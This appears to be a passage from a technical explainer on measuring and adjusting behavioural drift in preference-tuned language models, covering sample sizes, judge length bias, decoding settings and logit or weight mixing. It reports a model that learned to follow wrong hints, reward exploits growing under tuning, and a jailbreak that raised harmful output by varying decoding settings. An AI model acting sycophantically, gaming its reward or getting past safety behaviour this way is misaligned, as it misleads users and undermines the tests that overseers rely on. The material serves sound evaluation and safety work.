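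Soubki and colleagues tested this on a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarded only correctness, and varied how often the suggestion was right. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints each, and compared how often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer with how often it did so when the hint suggested a different one. This removes the effect of wrong answers that the model tends to choose regardless of the hint.

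When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. This is probably because following a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing among four options, and a small model is poor at arithmetic. The sum of the covariances over 100 training steps closely matched the measured change.

The close match mainly shows that the samples were large enough, because for a trait of the text itself, the equation holds exactly for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. The equation also needs the probabilities after each step, so it can account for a change only after it has happened. An auditor can still use it during training to see whether a behaviour is spreading and which responses are driving it. The estimate should cover one short interval at a time, because over a whole run the probability ratios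 become too extreme to average reliably.

### How many responses to collect

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent responses needed from each model is roughly

n = 15.7 · p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the midpoint of the two rates.

| Change to detect | Responses from each model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 390 |
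| 50% to 55% | 1,570 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,320 |

Repeated answers to one prompt give less information than the same number of answers to different prompts, because they tend to be alike. If each prompt has m answers with a correlation of ρ, the effective number of responses is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 16 answers to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,600 responses are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. Under greedy decoding, all 16 answers to a prompt are identical, so the 1,600 responses are equivalent to 100.

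Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of this loss, because differences between prompts partly cancel. To calculate the uncertainty, the auditor should find the difference between the models on each prompt, then resample whole prompts rather than single responses. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to simulated consumer choices by resampling the simulated people whose preferences it compares.

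They also found that common answers stabilise sooner than rare ones. They asked models to assign probabilities to 300 possible flight destinations. The five most probable destinations stabilised after a few responses, but the full list kept growing. For one departure airport, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model named 19 destinations after one response and 32 after 20, while an 8-billion-parameter model went from 29 to 100.

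A test can miss rare failures. If none of 300 independent responses is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Testing many behaviours can also produce false alarms. An auditor who runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level should expect two even if nothing has changed, and should repeat any striking result on fresh prompts.

### Automatic judges and long answers

Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. Preference tuning often makes answers longer, so a higher win rate may reflect extra length instead of better content. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) measured the effect by comparing a GPT-4 model with itself. Asking it to be concise lowered its win rate from 50% to 22.9%, and asking for more detail raised it to 64.3%.

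The length correction fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. But a longer answer can be a real improvement, as when a tuned model adds a warning that the baseline left out, and the correction may remove credit for it. An auditor should report the raw win rate, the corrected one and the average length of each model's answers. A sample of human judgements can show whether the extra text helped.

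Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias. The judge's decoding settings and instructions should stay the same across all comparisons, because the wording of the instructions alone can reverse a result. In the first tests of DPO, adding a request for concise summaries to the judge's instructions changed the winner.

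### Safety rates at other decoding settings

A safety rate measured at one decoding setting may not hold at another. Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request with either a refusal or an answer, and gives the answer a probability of 3%.

| Setting | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0% | 0.7% | 3% | 6.5% |

The model would give no harmful answers in a test with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, a user who tried 20 times would have a 46% chance of getting at least one. But lowering the temperature makes harmful answers more common when they are already the most probable, as with exploit C at β = 0.5.

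*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) reports attacks that raised the rate of harmful output from 0% to over 95% across 11 open models, largely by varying the decoding settings. The attacker could try many settings and keep the most harmful answer, so any single setting may have had a lower rate. The models are old, and current ones may be harder to attack. Still, anyone can change an open model's settings, so its developer should test a range of them.

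Sampling settings can also hide the effect of training on social bias. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that preference-tuned models expressed better sentiment towards every group in one set of tests, but showed biases similar to those of the underlying models when sampled at temperatures below 1. For a service that fixes its settings, the most relevant safety rate is the one measured at those settings, with as many attempts per prompt as a user can make. If the operator later changes the temperature or the cutoff, they need to repeat the safety tests, even though the weights are the same.

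## Changing the amount of drift without retraining

If an audit finds too much drift, a developer who still has the starting model can often reduce it without retraining. The developer can run both models and mix their next-token probabilities, or average their weights to get a single model. Both methods can also increase drift when tuning has changed the model too little.

### Mixing the two models' probabilities

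By the optimal-policy formula, the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(R/β) up to a constant. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, raise that ratio to a power λ, which turns exp(R/β) into exp(λR/β). Multiplying by the reference probability then gives the optimal policy for a penalty of β/λ:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π*(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ = π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π*(y)^λ.

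The formula gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. A λ of 0.5 effectively doubles β, and a λ of 2 effectively halves it. No reward model is needed, because the two models' probabilities already contain the reward.

In the A/B/C example, mixing the reference and the β = 1 policy with λ = 0.5 gives unscaled values of √(0.70 × 0.414) = 0.539 for A, √(0.29 × 0.467) = 0.368 for B and √(0.01 × 0.119) = 0.034 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.572, 0.391 and 0.037, which are the probabilities under the β = 2 policy.

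### Why temperature does not do the same

A response-level temperature of T also divides the reward by T, but it changes the reference as well:

π*(y)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(R(y)/(βT)).

Lowering λ to zero returns the mixture to the reference, whereas raising the temperature moves the output toward an even spread over all possible responses, most of which the reference would almost never produce. The table shows both methods applied to the β = 1 policy.

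| | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.572 | 0.391 | 0.037 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| T = 2 | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.206 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| λ = 2 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.21 | −0.86 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

In the table, λ = 0.5 and T = 2 weaken the reward by the same amount, but λ = 0.5 makes the exploit C rarer, while T = 2 makes it more common. An operator who raised the temperature to undo some of the tuning would increase the drift.

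Adding a KL penalty to the decoder doesn't help unless it measures distance from a different model. Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, treat decoding as an optimisation that weighs the model's own scores against penalties such as entropy or KL. Their KL term measures distance from the model's own next-token distribution. If that distribution is unmodified and the penalty has a weight of 1, the optimal solution is to square each token's probability and rescale, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.5.

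### Mixing token by token

A decoder can't rescale over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues mix the models at each token instead. If h_ref and h_tuned are the two models' logits, the next-token probabilities are

softmax[(1 − λ) · h_ref + λ · h_tuned],

where softmax is the usual conversion from logits to probabilities. This is exact for a single token but not for a longer response, because it ignores how much the models will disagree later.

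In the earlier example, both models give "Yes" and "No" equal probability and differ only after "No", where the reference splits 0.5 to 0.5 and the tuned model 0.8 to 0.2. Token-level mixing leaves "No" at 50% for every λ, but the exact mixture gives it a different probability.

| λ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability of "No" | 49% | 50% | 58% | 84% | 98% |

The error is small between the two models and grows quickly beyond the tuned one.

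The mixture is also inexact because a training run rarely reaches the optimal policy. It strengthens or weakens whatever the model learned, which may differ from the reward the developer wrote down.

### Comparison with retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training separate models at each β. On Reddit summaries, they tuned a T5-Large model at β = 0.1, then used λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Win rates for the mixed and retrained models generally agreed, even at high λ, and both showed that a penalty below 0.1 would have been better. The researchers also measured how often each model gave human-preferred summaries a higher average log-probability per token than rejected ones. On this measure, the results for the mixed and retrained models diverged as λ rose above 1.

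They also tried the method on Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Its MT-Bench score was already about as high as mixing could make it, and the score stayed close to that peak when λ was lowered to 0.5. This suggested that a stronger penalty would reduce conversational performance only slightly and might preserve other skills, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2.

| | Before DPO | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
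|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | | 7.37 | 7.23 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 36.5% | 12.7% | 30.0% |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 43.6% | 57.5% | 54.7% |

The stronger penalty recovered nearly three quarters of the lost mathematics score and kept about 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. These scores were measured on the retrained model, so they support using mixing to choose β more than using it to serve users.

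Mixing doubles decoding time and memory because both models have to run at every token. A developer can avoid this by searching over λ and then retraining once at the best value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to imitate the mixed distribution, which also removes this overhead during decoding but requires some training.

A developer can extend the formula to several tuned models, each with its own reward and its own λ. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing policies to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, notes that the combined change can be too small when the models were trained with GRPO or DPO. Both methods discard the reward's scale, so they produce updates of the same size whatever the reward, but averaging the log-ratios of models that learned unrelated things gives a smaller change. For two such models with equal weights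 and changes of equal size, the developer must multiply the average by √2 (about 1.4) to match a model trained on the combined reward. PPO with the penalty in the reward keeps the reward's original scale.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging produces a single set of weights, θ = (1 − λ)θ_start + λθ_tuned, so the result takes no more compute to run than either model. It would be identical to mixing the logits if the logits changed in exact proportion to the weights, which is roughly true when tuning has moved the weights only a little. Liu and colleagues found that averaging Zephyr's weights did worse on MT-Bench than mixing its logits.

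In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used averaging to recover skills that preference tuning had damaged, a loss called the *alignment tax*. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model by repeatedly drawing several answers to each prompt and training on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell.

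They then compared averaging to early stopping, penalties on weight changes, training only a small set of added weights, and imitation of the starting model. For a given reward, averaging preserved more skill than nearly all of these methods, and comparisons with a KL penalty in PPO led to similar conclusions. Averaging also beat continued training on pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when that text was four times the size of the preference-tuning data.

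They recommend giving the tuned weights a share of 0.2 and the starting model's weights the other 0.8, which in their tests reduced forgetting without hurting the reward. So small a share probably won't preserve the full effect of tuning in every model, so a developer should test several values.

Lin and colleagues' refined method gives the lower, middle and upper layers separate shares. With an average share of 0.2, it raised Zephyr-7B's reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%. A newer Zephyr model gained 1.3 points on reading and 0.2 on win rate. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, so chance could explain both changes in win rate. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not remove all of the alignment tax.

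*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) found that moving a tuned Gemma 7B model back towards its starting weights reduced KL proportionally more than reward. The optimal-policy formula predicts this. In the A/B/C example, reducing λ from 1 to 0.5 keeps 36% of the gain in proxy reward but only 16% of the KL.

The averaged models had a higher reward than checkpoints from the training runs at the same KL. Training longer and then averaging further back toward the starting model also beat shorter training, even at low KL. A developer might therefore do better to train past the intended divergence and average back than to stop early.

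But these comparisons used the proxy reward, which Ramé and colleagues consider accurate only at low KL, and they had no gold reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty could raise the proxy reward at a given KL without raising the gold reward, and the same could be true here. The averaged model also combined at least two separately trained policies, so the improvement may not come entirely from the step back. In side-by-side ratings, the full WARP procedure, which needs several reinforcement learning runs, did beat a single run whose KL reference was a moving average of the policy. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the step back either.

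### Going beyond the tuned model

A λ above 1 moves the model further in the direction that tuning took it. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) extrapolated the weights of twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their method, ExPO, corresponds to λ between 1.1 and 1.5. For each model, they chose the value that gave the highest score from an outside reward model.

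All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval, by an average of 4.4 percentage points, or 2.1 points with the correction for answer length. About half of the improvement may therefore have come from longer answers. The largest raw gain, from 36.1% to 46.2% for a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, shrank to 2.4 points with the correction. Scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests rose slightly overall.

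Zheng and colleagues also trained Zephyr models on different shares of one preference dataset.

| Share of the data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-corrected win rate after DPO | 9.1% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| The same after ExPO | 14.7% | 16.3% | 21.3% | 16.6% | 20.2% |

Extrapolating from the model trained on 20% of the data gave the best result. With 40% of the data, even slight extrapolation made answers much longer, and the gain was small. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to associate length with quality. Higher learning rates and extra passes through the data also reduced the benefit, which suggests that extrapolation works best on a lightly tuned model.

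The method requires a preference-tuned model and the SFT model it was trained directly from. Extrapolating from a base model to its SFT version made answers worse. So did extrapolating between models tuned from different base models, which could break the output completely. Extrapolating between two separately tuned models with the same base did not help either. Outsiders often can't meet this requirement, because the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen had released their final models without the SFT versions.

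Using a reward model to choose λ is risky when that model shares the flaws of the original reward model. In the A/B/C example, λ = 1.5 raises the average proxy reward from 0.82 to 1.38, but it also raises C's share from 12% to 31% and lowers the true reward from 0.23 to −0.17. A separate reward model that also overrated C would score this change as an improvement.

These measurements of averaging and extrapolation come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which gave fairly short answers. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so small errors at each token have more chances to accumulate. The same values of λ may not work for such a model.

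### Best-of-n as an alternative

If the tuned model has drifted too far, an operator can also return to the starting model and use best-of-n. This changes no weights and needs no access to logits, so it also works through a commercial service. Best-of-n generates and scores n responses for every answer shown, while mixing runs two models for each token. With n = 16, generation alone takes about eight times as much compute as mixing.

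Best-of-n limits how common an exploit can become, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n, however high the reward. In the A/B/C example, best-of-4 sampling from the reference has an average proxy reward of 0.84, close to the tuned model's 0.82 at β = 1. But C makes up only 4% of its answers, compared with 12% for the tuned model, and the true reward is 0.64 instead of 0.23. This is because best-of-n ranks C first but ignores how far ahead its score is. The protection disappears as n grows, and at n = 100, C would make up 63% of the answers.

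Fine-tuning on the winning responses, as Lin and colleagues did, moves the computation needed for sampling into training. It also brings back the forgetting they were trying to reduce.

### Faults that shrink with the gains

Lowering λ reduces all the changes that tuning made, including the useful ones. An extreme exploit loses probability fastest. At λ = 0.5, C keeps 24% of the probability it gained from tuning, while B keeps 57%. A fault that earns only an ordinary reward doesn't shrink this quickly. If an honest answer and a flattering one have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same at every λ, so lowering λ can't make the flattery rarer without making the honest answer rarer too.

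Liu and colleagues show the problem by training a small summarization model with a deliberately poor reward, based only on whether a summary was 40 to 50 tokens long. As λ rose, more summaries had the right length, but a judge preferred them to the starting model's summaries less often. Mixed and retrained models followed the same pattern. Lowering λ restored quality, but fewer summaries then had the rewarded length.

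Lowering λ can also remove a useful safety behaviour. When Liu and colleagues asked for instructions to make a fake credit card, Zephyr refused at λ = 1. At λ = 1/6 it condemned the crime but then offered a general overview, and at λ = 0 it gave steps to follow. At λ = 10 it still refused, but the text had begun to break down. An operator who lowers λ to recover a lost skill therefore has to repeat the safety tests at the new value. To remove flattery but keep the honest answers, the developer has to change the reward and retrain, for example by collecting new comparisons in which raters mark flattering answers as worse.
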